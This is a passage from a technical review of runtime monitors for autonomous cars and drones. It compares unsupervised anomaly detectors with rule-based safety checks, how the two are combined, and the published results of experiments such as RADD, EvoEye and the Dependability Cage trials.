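Here *σ* is the predicted spread. An error of 4 units scores 8 if *σ* is 1, but only 1.9 if *σ* is 4. A model that handles spikes or changes of driving mode by predicting a large spread everywhere would therefore miss real faults. To avoid this, STREAM-VAE blends several predictions for each signal and can change the blend when, for example, the car moves from city streets to a highway.

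Özer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, tested the design on 40,000 records of eight signals from real test drives. They inserted synthetic faults into about 9% of the records, in the form of spikes, drifts, sudden shifts in level, changes in variability, frozen signals and broken correlations. They compared detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.09 here. STREAM-VAE scored 0.532, the best of the eleven models, and the next best scored 0.498.

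The value of the two paths is less clear. In a separate set of tests, the full model scored 0.309, compared with 0.297 with only the drift path and 0.254 with only the spike path. The 0.012 gap between the full model and the drift-only version is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the spike path may add little to this measure.

STREAM-VAE has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.794 at its fixed threshold. But the scoring method gives credit for a whole fault if the detector flags any part of it, so one flag during a fault of 100 readings counts as 100 correct flags. The paper also reports a recall of only 11% at a 1% false positive rate, which may be better than it sounds. Flagging the highest-scoring 1% of all records, about 400, could catch at most 11.2% of the 3,574 anomalous ones, and the two best models both reached 11.0%. If the team calculated recall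 this way, nearly all of those flags were correct.

An autoencoder can also miss a fault because it reconstructs its input too well. Suppose the steering wheel turns normally but the car no longer responds with the usual sideways acceleration. Each signal looks plausible by itself, and a flexible model may reproduce both accurately even though they no longer match. The same team's next detector, AxonAD, presented in *Surprised by Attention* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026), adds a second score for this case. It uses a neural network with attention, which determines which other readings in a time window the network draws on when it processes each one. Attention relies on lists of numbers called queries, which change predictably during normal driving. AxonAD predicts each query from earlier data and measures the angle between the predicted and actual queries. A large angle suggests that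 the relationships between signals have changed.

AxonAD rescales the reconstruction error and the query mismatch, using the median and spread of each in normal data, and then adds them. If the threshold for the sum is 3, AxonAD flags a window that scores 1.8 on one and 1.9 on the other, even though neither score would be enough alone.

The main test used 80,000 time steps of 19 signals from inside a vehicle. The detectors trained on the first half, which had no known anomalies, and were tested on the second half, which contained 30 annotated anomalies. AxonAD's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.285, against 0.128 for the next best detector. This is a large improvement, but the score is still low. It isn't comparable with STREAM-VAE's 0.532 because the datasets differ. The evidence for adding the two scores is mixed. On 20 series from a public benchmark that is not specific to vehicles,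 the sum did better on average than either score alone, but it beat both on only 8 series.

### How detectors go wrong

Harmless novelty caused the flags on healthy drones in new places and on simulated cars that drove safely through rain. More varied training data reduces such flags, but it also widens the range of readings that the detector accepts, which may then include some faults.

Faults can look normal if they are steady. In one of Tan and colleagues' simulated faults, the barometer status stayed at 0 for a whole flight when it should have been 1. The five-detector vote flagged only 2.5% of the readings, which they attribute to the absence of sudden changes. They give a similar explanation for the steady wind, which caused constant instability that the models could group together. *Outlier Detection Techniques* (Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek, 2009) explains that clustering methods treat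 a large set of similar abnormal points as another cluster. This is a particular risk for a detector that refits its model with new data included, as RADD's version of OPTICS does. The lack of rescaling may also have hidden the barometer fault, because a change from 1 to 0 is small compared with ordinary changes in features with larger ranges.

Training data may contain faults. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 supposedly normal calibration readings come from a failing sensor and have the 20 highest scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile then falls in the middle of the faulty scores, so the detector will miss about half of the readings when the same fault happens again. According to scikit-learn's documentation, some methods need clean training data while others allow for some outliers, and one-class support vector machines are sensitive to outliers. In tests on industrial images, *SPARC* (2026)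 adjusted existing detectors to new conditions using eight supposedly normal images. The adjustment still helped the detectors identify defective items when three of the eight images showed defects. When four did, the benefit was small on average and the detectors became worse at locating the defects.

Finally, inputs can look alike but mean different things. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, give the example of two similar scenes with pedestrians near a zebra crossing, one where a car must stop and one where it may proceed. They studied the problem with handwritten digits, training an autoencoder on every digit except 2, 3 and 5 and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. The detector missed 83% of the unfamiliar digits, presumably because they are made of much the same strokes as the familiar ones.

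Rausch and colleagues then redesigned the network and narrowed its code to seven numbers, one for each familiar digit. This cut the misses to 8%, but the detector also flagged 8 of 100 familiar digits, more than the 1% expected from the threshold. Another version ran a digit classifier on both the original image and its reconstruction, and flagged the image if the two results differed. This caught all 100 unfamiliar digits but also flagged 20 of the 100 familiar ones. The researchers argue that false positives matter less for safety than misses, but a car that stopped for a fifth of ordinary scenes would be unusable.

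Digits are also far simpler than roads. In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) noted that most of the comparable detectors they reviewed had been tested only on simple image sets of this kind, and used real street scenes for their own evaluation. There is some evidence from real data that the underlying problem exists in driving too. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) looked for perception failures by comparing two models he had trained for the same task in different ways. The failures he found occurred most often in seemingly normal situations, where a detector that checks only whether the input looks unusual would probably miss them.

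## What should the monitor decide when the checks agree or disagree?

Two yes-or-no checks can produce four combinations of results, and the designer has to choose a decision for each before the vehicle sets off. The most complete published example is RADD, a monitor that Tan and colleagues tested on simulated drones. The meaning of RADD's flags depends partly on where its rules come from.

### How RADD produces its two flags

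Many relationships between a drone's signals hold for only part of a flight. The throttle should be at zero before takeoff, for example, but not during it. RADD therefore divides each flight into five phases. The logs do not record these phases, so the monitor infers them from other entries:

| Phase | Sign that it has begun |
| --- | --- |
| Initialisation | The flight mode is "stabilise" |
| Takeoff | The flight mode changes to "auto" |
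| On mission | The drone reaches its planned takeoff altitude |
| Return to origin | The drone reaches its last waypoint |
| Landing | The drone is back at its original coordinates |

RADD has 44 rules. Tan and colleagues mined most of them from 30 sets of flight data with Apriori, an algorithm for finding values that often occur together. A roll reading such as −0.00030842 almost never repeats exactly, so they first replaced such numbers with ranges based on the lowest and highest values in the data. Apriori counts how often each range or value occurs and discards the rare ones. It then combines the rest into pairs, discards the rare pairs, and continues with larger combinations.

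Discarding rare values early saves work because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. Suppose a takeoff log has 1,000 rows and Apriori keeps whatever occurs in at least 900 of them. The barometer status is 1 in all 1,000 rows, the throttle is between 0 and 80 in 990, and the drone faces north in 300. Apriori drops "faces north" and doesn't count the pairs that include it. The other two values occur together in 990 rows, which gives the candidate rule that if the barometer status is 1 during takeoff, the throttle is between 0 and 80.

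A few of the mined rules are universal, meaning they should hold throughout every flight. Most of these concern sensors, such as the GPS receiver and barometer, whose status should stay constant. Phase-specific rules should hold throughout one phase. Tan and colleagues kept a candidate rule for a phase if it held for 99% of the readings, then examined the exceptions. In their throttle example, a single reading of 80.12 fell outside the range of 0 to 80, so they widened the range to include it.

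Drone industry experts helped write the remaining rules, which limit the delay between a command and the drone's response. The team set the limit by flying real DJI drones. The longest delay under normal circumstances was about 2 seconds, so a longer one breaks a rule.

Most of RADD's rules come from logs, and people only reviewed them, so what a flag means depends on where the rule came from. A range taken from past flights is a simple description of normal operation, so a drone that leaves it may only have done something new, whereas a drone that exceeds a legal height limit has broken the law even if many others do the same.

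The second flag is the majority vote of the five detectors described earlier.

### RADD's decision table

| Rule flag | Detector flag | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Anomaly |
| Yes | No | Anomaly |
| No | Yes | Anomaly |
| No | No | No anomaly |

This is an OR merge, because a flag from either check is enough. The decision is the same in three of the table's four cases, but RADD also shows the operator which rule the drone broke or that the detectors voted for an anomaly. A designer can therefore choose a different response for each case.

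### Both checks flag

Flags from both checks are usually the clearest sign of a fault. When Tan and colleagues shut off a simulated drone's engine mid-flight, each check flagged more than 90% of the readings as the drone spiralled down.

But the monitor can choose the wrong response even when both checks are right to flag a reading. In another test, the team took the log of a simulated flight and set the roll to π radians (180 degrees) in every row. Both checks flagged every reading. The log showed a drone flying upside down, but only the recorded value was wrong. A fallback that turned the drone over to correct this could have caused a crash. It would be safer to compare the roll with other motion readings first, and to choose a fallback that does not depend on the suspect signal.

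The rules and the detectors also flagged some of the same readings on healthy flights. The false positive rate was 2.33% with the rules alone and stayed at 2.33% when the team added the detectors, so every healthy reading that the detectors flagged must also have broken a rule. Because both checks use the same signals, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent checks.

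### Only a rule flags

A rule-only flag suggests a problem that is too steady or too common to look unusual. Moderate wind and a barometer status stuck at 0 both produced mostly rule-only flags on RADD's simulated drones. For cars, an everyday example is tailgating.

The rule check may also be wrong. A mined range may exclude a harmless value that never occurred in the training flights. RADD could also apply the rules for the wrong phase, since it infers the phase from signals that may themselves be faulty. If the altitude reading is too low, for instance, RADD may still classify the drone as taking off after it has levelled off, and flag it for breaking a takeoff rule.

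The right response depends on which rule is broken. If the vehicle breaks a hard limit, such as the minimum stopping distance, it should respond at once. If a reading falls slightly outside a range mined from data, the monitor can record it and wait to see whether the next few do too.

Sometimes a person can resolve the conflict. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario for an automated delivery van, tried out with a model car. The monitor calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering angle, and triggers an emergency stop if an obstacle enters the zone. When the road narrows, the van stops. A remote driver looks at the sensor data and switches the van to a limited mode with a lower speed and a smaller safe zone, which is acceptable because a slower van needs less room to stop. The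 van then drives through the gap.

### Why a silent detector should not cancel a mandatory rule

When an anomaly detector raises no alarm, the current data resembles the data it was fitted to, but this doesn't show whether the car has enough room to stop. Close following is common, so a monitor that ignored violations of the distance rule whenever the scene looked ordinary would ignore most cases of it.

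*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives an example of a plan's overall score overriding a safety rule. It compares several safety systems for simulated cars, one of which requests braking when the car breaks a safe-distance rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. That system replaces the car's original plan only if the new plan scores higher, and the score combines safety with other aims such as making progress. When animals crossed the road in one encounter, the rule triggered a braking request, but the original plan scored higher. The car kept going and braked too late to prevent a collision.

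In a separate run of the same encounter, a monitor that measures the planner's uncertainty did not trigger. Such a monitor is not strictly an unsupervised anomaly detector, but it could fill a similar role. Nobody tested the two together, but a merged monitor that required both to fire would also have ignored the braking request. The system that *AutoAgent0* introduces stopped the car and held it until the animals had crossed.

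Giving rules priority can keep a car from finishing its route if the only response is to brake, because braking can leave it stuck behind an obstacle. On 160 simulated routes, adding the safe-distance rule reduced the share that the car completed successfully from 63.8% to 55.6%, even though the scoring step blocked some of the braking. The new system raised the share to 83.8%, partly because it could plan a way around obstacles. So it makes sense to reserve this priority for a few mandatory rules and to give the vehicle some way to continue after it stops.

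### Only the detector flags

In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, a simulated drone flew with its actuators limited to 70% of capacity. It was slightly unstable throughout the flight, but its signals mostly stayed within the ranges the rules allow. About three-fifths of the readings RADD flagged on this flight were flagged only by the anomaly detector.

This is the kind of subtle fault that detectors are supposed to find, but a healthy drone in an unfamiliar place or a car driving safely through rain can produce the same pattern. The flag alone does not show which has happened, so the vehicle should first respond in a way it can easily reverse. A car could slow down slightly and leave a larger gap, while the monitor could start recording and look for a second sign of trouble.

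Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, recommend reserving more disruptive responses for more precise alarms. They studied a driving model that writes a short explanation of its next action and produces a path. Their monitor, tested on simulated cars, checks whether the path matches the explanation. At the strictest threshold, 77% to 88% of the best version's alarms were correct, depending on the AI model that judged the match, but it caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. They consider this suitable for a disruptive response such as a fallback manoeuvre. At the loosest threshold, the monitor caught at least 88% of the mismatches, but fewer than half of its alarms were correct, which is good enough only for a minor response such as logging the plan for review.

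An anomaly detector could use two thresholds in the same way, with a low one to start a recording and a high one to slow the car. The right response also depends on speed. In Aslam and colleagues' test, an emergency stop for a person lying in the road was sensible because the car was in a parking lot, but on a motorway the same stop for an unusual but harmless object could cause a crash.

### Neither check flags

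When neither check raises a flag, the monitor usually lets the vehicle carry on without an alert, but the lack of flags does not prove that the vehicle is safe. Yu and colleagues collected 15 unsafe plans that a driving model had produced in hazardous simulated scenes. They applied SelfOracle, the detector based on reconstruction error, and a rule that checks for other road users in the area the car could reach within two seconds. The rule flagged four of the plans, and SelfOracle flagged one or two, depending on the type of autoencoder. Even if the two checks never flagged the same plan, both missed at least nine of the 15.

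Yu and colleagues picked the scenes because they were hazardous and used both checks as simple points of comparison, so the result doesn't estimate how often such a pair would miss danger on real roads. It is still a good reason for an operator's screen to display "no fault detected" instead of "safe". Engineers should also record and review a random sample of moments when neither check raises a flag, because recordings that start only after a flag can't show what both checks miss.

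### Separate responses in the Connected Dependability Cage

RADD makes the same decision whichever check fires. The Connected Dependability Cage, which Aslam and colleagues tried on a Volkswagen ID.3, has a separate response for each of its two monitors.

The rule-like half, called the Function Monitor, compares the outputs of several AI perception models rather than checking how the car drives. First, it calculates a safe zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and ignores any object outside that zone. It then compares the models' estimates of each remaining object's type, distance and dimensions. Engineers set the permitted differences through a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which examines how a malfunction could cause harm and how serious the harm would be. A majority of the models must confirm every object in the zone. If one model deviates too much,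 the car excludes its output and continues with the others.

The Anomaly Monitor checks for objects or behaviour that the training data did not contain. If it detects any, the car switches to a perception program that does not use AI. Excluding one model would not help much, because the scene may be unfamiliar to all of them. The non-AI program clusters nearby lidar points and fits a simple shape to each cluster, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian.

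These responses follow from what each monitor tests, which seems a better basis for a decision than the number of flags. In some systems, a flag may be a reason *not* to brake. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system that also combines an anomaly detector with a set of rules. The detector examines camera images in which the system has found a possible pedestrian, and the rules check whether the scene is physically plausible. A flag from either is a reason to doubt that the pedestrian is real, and so that the vehicle needs to brake.

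The Dependability Cage trials did not test the separate responses. In the trial with the picture of a car on a box, the two perception models disagreed and the car made an emergency stop. The disagreement showed that something was wrong but not which model to exclude, which a third model could have settled by majority vote. Neither model was entirely right, since the obstacle was real but was not the truck that the camera model reported. Excluding the camera model might have left the car with no recognised object at that spot. Stopping was probably the best choice available.

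The anomaly flag in the other trial also led to an emergency stop, so neither trial validated the switch to the fallback perception program. Aslam and colleagues also do not specify how the two monitors should interact. If both fire at once, the switch would presumably take priority, because it replaces all the AI models, including the inconsistent one.

The project has rarely run the two monitors together. Researchers proposed the pair in 2018, calling them the "qualitative monitor" and the "quantitative monitor". By 2021, according to Rausch and colleagues, the qualitative monitor had performed well on an industrial prototype of a highway pilot, with data from German motorways. They were still working on the anomaly detector, using the handwritten digits described earlier.

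The delivery van project that Aniculaesei and colleagues describe built only the qualitative monitor. On a test track, this monitor stopped a full-size vehicle, travelling at roughly 5 to 20 kilometres per hour, at least a metre before a stationary obstacle. A second delivery project, described in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023), also left out the anomaly monitor, while Habib and colleagues studied anomaly detection by itself. The Volkswagen had versions of both monitors, but its separate trials do not show what happens when they disagree.

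### When a check has no valid result

A four-row table works only if both checks have run, their results are current, and they apply to the situation. Any of these conditions can fail.

Sometimes a check can't run because its input is missing. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, tested an earlier Function Monitor on a one-eighth-scale model car. The monitor's display was green if the camera and lidar models agreed, red if they disagreed, and black if the monitor was receiving no data. Without the third colour, an operator might mistake a broken connection for agreement.

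A green display did not mean that the road was clear, because the monitor also reported agreement when neither model detected anything in the safe zone. That is correct on an empty road, but the display would also be green if both models missed the same pedestrian. In one test, the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy that the other camera missed. The display was green while the dummy stood outside the safe zone and red when it stood inside.

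The delivery van's monitor treats a missing input as a broken rule. It measures the sharpness of each camera image and triggers an emergency stop if it falls too low. In one scenario, leaves cover the front camera, and the postman who travels with the van removes them because the remote driver can't. The van stays in the emergency stop until the remote driver selects another mode. Stopping is reasonable for a slow delivery van, but a car that loses its anomaly detector on a motorway might do better to slow down and take the next exit while its safety rules continue to run.

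A stale result comes from a check that ran too long ago. On a Raspberry Pi 4, RADD's rules took almost no time and four of its detectors took about 10 to 20 milliseconds each. OPTICS took about 1.25 seconds because it refits its model for every new reading. Tan and colleagues consider the total of 1.3 seconds acceptable because an operator also needs time to read the alert and decide what to do. But if readings arrive once per second and RADD processes them all in order, it falls further behind with each one, and the result for the sixtieth arrives about 19 seconds late. The rules could already be checking the current reading, so the two flags in the table would come from readings taken at different times.

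RADD could avoid most of this delay without changing its decisions by running OPTICS only when exactly two of the four fast detectors find an anomaly. If three or more do, they already form a majority, and if fewer than two do, OPTICS can't create one. More generally, each flag should carry the time of the reading it describes, and the monitor should stop using the flag after a fixed time limit. The model-car monitor has such a limit because its two sensors work at different rates. If an object reaches the limit before the other model has confirmed it, the monitor reports a disagreement and removes the object.

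Finally, a check may not apply, such as a rule about red lights on a road without traffic lights. Yu and colleagues' monitor compares the path with the driving model's explanation, which is useful only if the explanation is reliable. Human reviewers judged a third of 150 explanations unreliable, mostly because the explanations described something that was not there. Yu and colleagues used human labels to exclude these cases, but a monitor on a moving car could not do that.

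RADD's table could be extended to cover missing results, for example like this:

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | No valid detector result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A rule fails** | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| **All applicable rules hold** | Alert | Continue | Continue with more caution |
| **No valid rule result** | Alert | Continue with more caution | Fallback |

A stale result counts as no valid result here. The monitor skips rules that do not apply and uses the rest, so the bottom row covers cases where it can't evaluate any rule, or can't evaluate a mandatory rule that does apply. If another rule fails in the meantime, the top row takes priority.

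## Does the pair detect more than either check alone?

The pair detects more than either check alone on simulated drones, but the whole measured gain over rules alone comes from one of six faults. Tan and colleagues ran RADD's rules, its five-detector vote and the two together on the same flights, so readers can work out what each check contributed. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on cars, although several experiments from 2026 come close.

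### RADD's results on six faults

The simulated drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source flight control program. The base log of normal flight has 450 rows, each with the readings from one moment. The team then created six faults and kept only the parts of each log in which the fault was present. Recall is therefore the share of all rows in a test that a check flagged:

| Fault | Rows | Rules | Detector vote | Pair |
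| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong wind, mission not completed | 674 | 99.40% | 75.07% | 99.40% |
| Moderate wind, mission completed | 424 | 96.93% | 1.17% | 96.93% |
| Actuators limited to 70% | 470 | 28.08% | 64.25% | 68.08% |
| Roll stuck at 180 degrees | 213 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Barometer status stuck at 0 | 356 | 100% | 2.52% | 100% |
| Engine shut off | about 74 | 98.64% | 91.89% | 98.64% |
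| Average | | 87.2% | 55.8% | 93.8% |

The paper does not list the size of the engine test, but its percentages fit a log of 74 rows.

The pair's average recall is 6.7 percentage points higher than that of the rules. This difference comes entirely from the actuator fault, one of six, on which the pair gained 40 points. On the other five faults, the pair and the rules have the same recall. The rules missed only 18 rows across those five tests, so the detectors could add little, and the vote missed all 18 as well.

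In the actuator test, the percentages correspond to 132 rows flagged by the rules, 302 by the vote and 320 by the pair. Both checks therefore flagged 114 rows, the rules alone flagged 18, the vote alone flagged 188, and neither flagged 150. If the two checks had fired independently, the pair would have caught about 74% of the rows instead of 68%. The greater overlap would make sense if both checks tend to fire when the drone is least stable. Tan and colleagues think the loss of power was too mild to show up in every part of the flight.

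Flagging more rows doesn't necessarily mean detecting more faults. In the actuator test, the rules alone flagged 28% of the rows, far more than on healthy flights, so an operator with only the rules would probably have noticed that something was wrong. The pair's extra flags may have made the warning earlier or steadier, but the percentages don't show when each check first raised a flag.

The pair did better than the detectors alone on five of the six faults, and by more than 95 points on two of them. Some of this advantage comes from how the team built the tests. One of RADD's rules requires the barometer status to be 1, and the team simulated a broken barometer by setting that status to 0 in the log, so a recall of 100% was almost guaranteed. This result confirms that the rule works, but it doesn't show how well rules would catch a sensor fault that nobody had anticipated.

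### What voting lost and what it prevented

The vote missed most of the readings in moderate wind and with the stuck barometer, partly because both conditions were steady. The need for three votes made this worse. These are the shares of rows that each detector flagged:

| Test | k-means | DBSCAN | OPTICS | Local outlier factor | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy flights | 0% | 0.58% | 0% | 87.13% | 15.2% |
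| Strong wind | 55.34% | 3.1% | 76.56% | 97.03% | 84.42% |
| Moderate wind | 0% | 3.1% | 50.0% | 96.11% | 1.65% |
| Actuators at 70% | 59.78% | 0.85% | 74.89% | 99.57% | 75.1% |
| Roll stuck | 100% | 2.83% | 75.94% | 100% | 100% |
| Barometer stuck | 0% | 0.84% | 24.43% | 69.66% | 3.65% |
| Engine shut off | 91.89% | 20.2% | 0% | 98.6% | 91.89% |

A row needed three votes to be flagged. In moderate wind, the local outlier factor and OPTICS could provide two, so at least one had to come from k-means, DBSCAN or the support vector machine. Together, those three flagged at most 4.8% of the rows, so the vote's recall could not have exceeded that. The same calculation gives a limit of 4.5% for the barometer fault.

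In strong wind, the vote missed a quarter of the rows. Tan and colleagues traced the misses to a period when the drone was struggling with the wind and some of its readings looked like those from the main part of a normal mission.

The voting requirement also protected RADD from the local outlier factor's many false positives. K-means and OPTICS flagged no rows from healthy flights, so a false positive required the other three detectors to agree. DBSCAN, one of those three, flagged only 0.58% of these rows, so the vote's false positive rate could be no higher.

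Recall on these tests is a weak measure by itself because every row in the fault tests counts as anomalous, so a monitor that flagged every reading would score 100%. The local outlier factor averages 93.5% recall over the six faults, almost the same as the pair's 93.8%, but only because it flags nearly every reading.

OPTICS might have complemented the rules better than the vote did. Its average recall is only 50.3%, below the vote's 55.8%, and it missed the engine failure completely, but the rules already caught that failure. An OR merge of the rules and OPTICS would have caught at least 74.89% of the rows in the actuator test, more than RADD's 68.08%, without adding any false positives on the healthy flights. This choice benefits from hindsight, and OPTICS is by far the slowest of the five detectors. Still, the result is a reason to choose a detector for the faults it catches that the rules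 miss, rather than for its recall alone.

### Two false positive rates for the same pair

The paper reports the pair's false positive rate as 2.33% in its main results but as 0.0292, or 2.92%, in its comparison with another system. Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a single row may account for it.

All the percentages for healthy flights fit a log of 171 rows, although the paper lists 278 for this dataset. Assuming 171 rows, the rules flagged four and the vote flagged one. Together they flagged four rows (2.3%) if the vote's row was also flagged by the rules, or five (2.9%) if it wasn't.

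The two checks' false positives overlapped only if the lower figure is right, and one row is too little evidence to conclude much either way.

The false positive rate is also uncertain. Even if the rows were independent, four false positives in 171 rows would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 6%. Rows from the same flight are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### The comparison with DronLomaly

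The other system is DronLomaly, a monitor based on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that processes sequences. It learns to predict a drone's next readings from normal flight logs, and raises a flag when the actual readings differ too much from the prediction. Tan and colleagues ran it on their own test flights with three thresholds, measured in standard deviations:

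| Monitor | Healthy rows flagged | Average recall, six faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DronLomaly, 2 standard deviations | 37.8% | 62.1% |
| DronLomaly, 2.5 standard deviations | 17.8% | 32.2% |
| DronLomaly, 3 standard deviations | 13.0% | 23.7% |
| RADD | 2.9% | 93.8% |

RADD did better than DronLomaly on every fault except the stuck roll reading, which both systems caught in every row. At the loosest threshold, DronLomaly flagged healthy rows more often (38%) than rows with moderate wind (31%), the actuator fault (37%) or the barometer fault (26%), so a flag from it was no evidence of any of these three faults.

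Shar, Minn and colleagues originally reported very different results in *DronLomaly*, with an average recall of 96.8% and a precision of 96.3% on logs from three drone control programs. Three of those researchers also worked on RADD, so unfamiliarity with DronLomaly is unlikely to explain the difference. The LSTM network may have learned the particular sequences in its training flights and treated new routes as abnormal. Tan and colleagues also note that it needs much more training data than RADD.

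Comparing RADD with DronLomaly does not test pairing, because RADD's rules alone had higher recall on four faults and equal recall on a fifth. To test whether pairing helps an LSTM, researchers would have to add the same rules to it and measure the change.

### How far the drone results reach

The experiment used simulated flights, and Tan and colleagues say they cannot generalise from these to all possible drone faults. The simulator offered few environmental settings to vary and could not simulate many faults, such as those caused by human error. They suggest adding real flight logs in future work.

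The experiment is also smaller than its number of rows suggests. The roughly 2,200 faulty rows represent only six faults, and consecutive rows in a log are usually similar. The case for adding detectors depends on the actuator result, which comes from one level of damage. With the actuators at 90% of capacity, the drone might have flown too normally for either check to detect the fault. At lower capacities it could not take off.

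The team removed the healthy parts of the faulty flights, so the tests also leave out the moment when a drone goes from normal to faulty. An operator would want to know how long the monitor takes to react to that change and whether it stops flagging when the problem ends.

### EvoEye: rules and a detector on the same simulated drives

The closest experiment on cars is EvoEye, from July 2026. Cheng and colleagues compared two rule-based checks, an unsupervised detector and a new monitor of their own. Baidu's Apollo software drove a simulated car in traffic in the CARLA simulator. Apollo processed simulated sensor data instead of receiving the true positions of other vehicles, so the monitors had to work despite its perception errors.

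The new monitor, FusionMonitor, reads the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules. It works in three steps:

1. A small neural network for each module converts its output into a list of numbers. The number of nearby objects changes, so the perception and prediction networks process each object separately and then combine the results.
2. Another network merges the four lists into one description of the current frame, which is one moment of the drive.
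3. A third network processes the last ten frames and produces a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds.

FusionMonitor was trained on labelled collisions, so it is not an unsupervised detector. BlindSpotEvolver, the second part of EvoEye, searches for simulated drives on which FusionMonitor's scores are badly wrong and retrains FusionMonitor on them. All of this happens before the monitor goes into a vehicle.

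The two rule-based checks were time to collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and the unsupervised detector was SelfOracle, the autoencoder for camera images. The team adjusted each monitor's threshold on safe drives to target a false positive rate of 5% or 1%. For RSS, they did this by changing the safety margins, so the results apply to a tuned version of the rule.

There were two scenarios. On a highway, six other vehicles overtook, cut in and braked suddenly. At an intersection without a protected turn, five others turned or crossed in front of the car. The test drives included 25 collisions in 100 highway runs and 92 in 177 intersection runs. This is the recall for individual frames, before any retraining by BlindSpotEvolver:

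| Monitor | Highway, 5% target | Highway, 1% target | Intersection, 5% target | Intersection, 1% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |

On the highway, RSS and SelfOracle performed about equally well. At the intersection, SelfOracle caught roughly twice as many unsafe frames. RADD's rules did much better than its detectors on average, so neither kind of check is reliably stronger. Cheng and colleagues suggest that rules did poorly on the highway because vehicles can have similar positions and speeds in safe and unsafe moments just before another car cuts in. Errors in Apollo's perception may also have made the rules less accurate.

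FusionMonitor had the highest recall in every column. Its 6.8-point lead over RSS on the highway at the 1% target is uncertain because its results had a standard deviation of 9 points across three training runs. It also had an advantage over SelfOracle because its training drives came from the same two scenarios as the test and included 143 labelled collisions.

Most of that lead seems to come from learning with labels rather than from combining modules. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version that used only perception data, which is roughly the information available to RSS. At the 5% target on the highway, the F1 score was 25.7% for this version, 28.4% for the full monitor and 21.2% for RSS. At the intersection, the scores were 63.2%, 64.8% and 31.2%, respectively. At the 1% target, a version using only Apollo's traffic predictions scored higher than the full monitor in both scenarios,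 although the differences were within the variation between runs.

Retraining raised recall on the highway from 47.0% to 53.9% at the 5% target. Adding the same number of randomly chosen drives raised it to 51.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from having more data. At the intersection, retraining raised recall only from 76.3% to 77.6%.

Cheng and colleagues did not test a rule combined with SelfOracle, and their results allow only rough bounds on how well such a pair would perform. Suppose a monitor flagged a frame whenever either RSS or SelfOracle did, with both set to the 5% false positive target. Its recall on the highway would be between 31.8%, if SelfOracle caught only frames that RSS also caught, and 62.4%, if the two never caught the same frame. At the intersection, its recall would be between 52.5% and 79.4%. FusionMonitor's recall falls within both ranges. The pair's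 false positive rate would be between about 5% and 10%, so a fair comparison would require stricter thresholds for the pair.

### Newer tests on cars

Yu and colleagues published a similar comparison in August 2026. Besides the 15 hazardous plans described earlier, they ran SelfOracle and the same two-second rule about nearby road users on 100 plans from more varied scenes, which a simulator had reconstructed from real drives. Nine of the plans were unsafe:

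| Check | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | Safe plans flagged, of 91 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 |
| SelfOracle, single-layer autoencoder | 3 | 16 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 |
| Rule or single-layer SelfOracle, possible range | 4 to 7 | 33 to 49 |

The last row is again calculated rather than measured. Even if the two checks never caught the same unsafe plan, the pair would have missed two of the nine while flagging at least 36% of the safe plans. The best version of Yu and colleagues' own monitor, which compares each plan with the driving model's explanation, caught seven unsafe plans and raised 18 false alarms. With only nine unsafe plans, one more detection changes recall by 11 points, so none of these figures is precise.

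SelfOracle was at a disadvantage in this test because it checks the camera image, not the planned path. If the planned path turns into a kerb on an ordinary street, the image may look normal. Pairing SelfOracle with a rule about nearby road users would not catch this error either, because a kerb is not a road user.

One experiment merged the two kinds of check on a simulated vehicle, but its purpose was to measure wear on trucks. In *A Dual-Stream Physics-Augmented Unsupervised Architecture for Runtime Embedded Vehicle Health Monitoring*, Spotorno and Fröhlich (2026) combined an autoencoder, which processes acceleration and speed, with formulas for the load on the suspension, engine and brakes. They rescaled both results and used the larger as the final score. With a single threshold, this is equivalent to an OR merge, because the larger score exceeds the threshold whenever either score does.

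The main example is a heavy truck climbing a hill at a steady speed. A 13,500-kilogram truck travelling at 10 metres per second up a 5% slope needs about 66 kilowatts just to gain height. Its speed and acceleration barely change, so the autoencoder reconstructs them well and does not flag the climb. The load formula includes the slope and the truck's mass, so its score rises. The correlation between the autoencoder's error and the load on the engine and transmission was only 0.03 across 192,857 three-second windows from a simulated fire engine.

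This is good evidence that an autoencoder can overlook a steady condition, as RADD's detectors did in moderate wind. It is weaker evidence for the pair, because the researchers used the load formulas both as half of the monitor and to measure what the autoencoder had missed, so adding the formulas was bound to catch those misses. The researchers also did not report recall for the merged score, and an engine under heavy load is not necessarily a safety problem.

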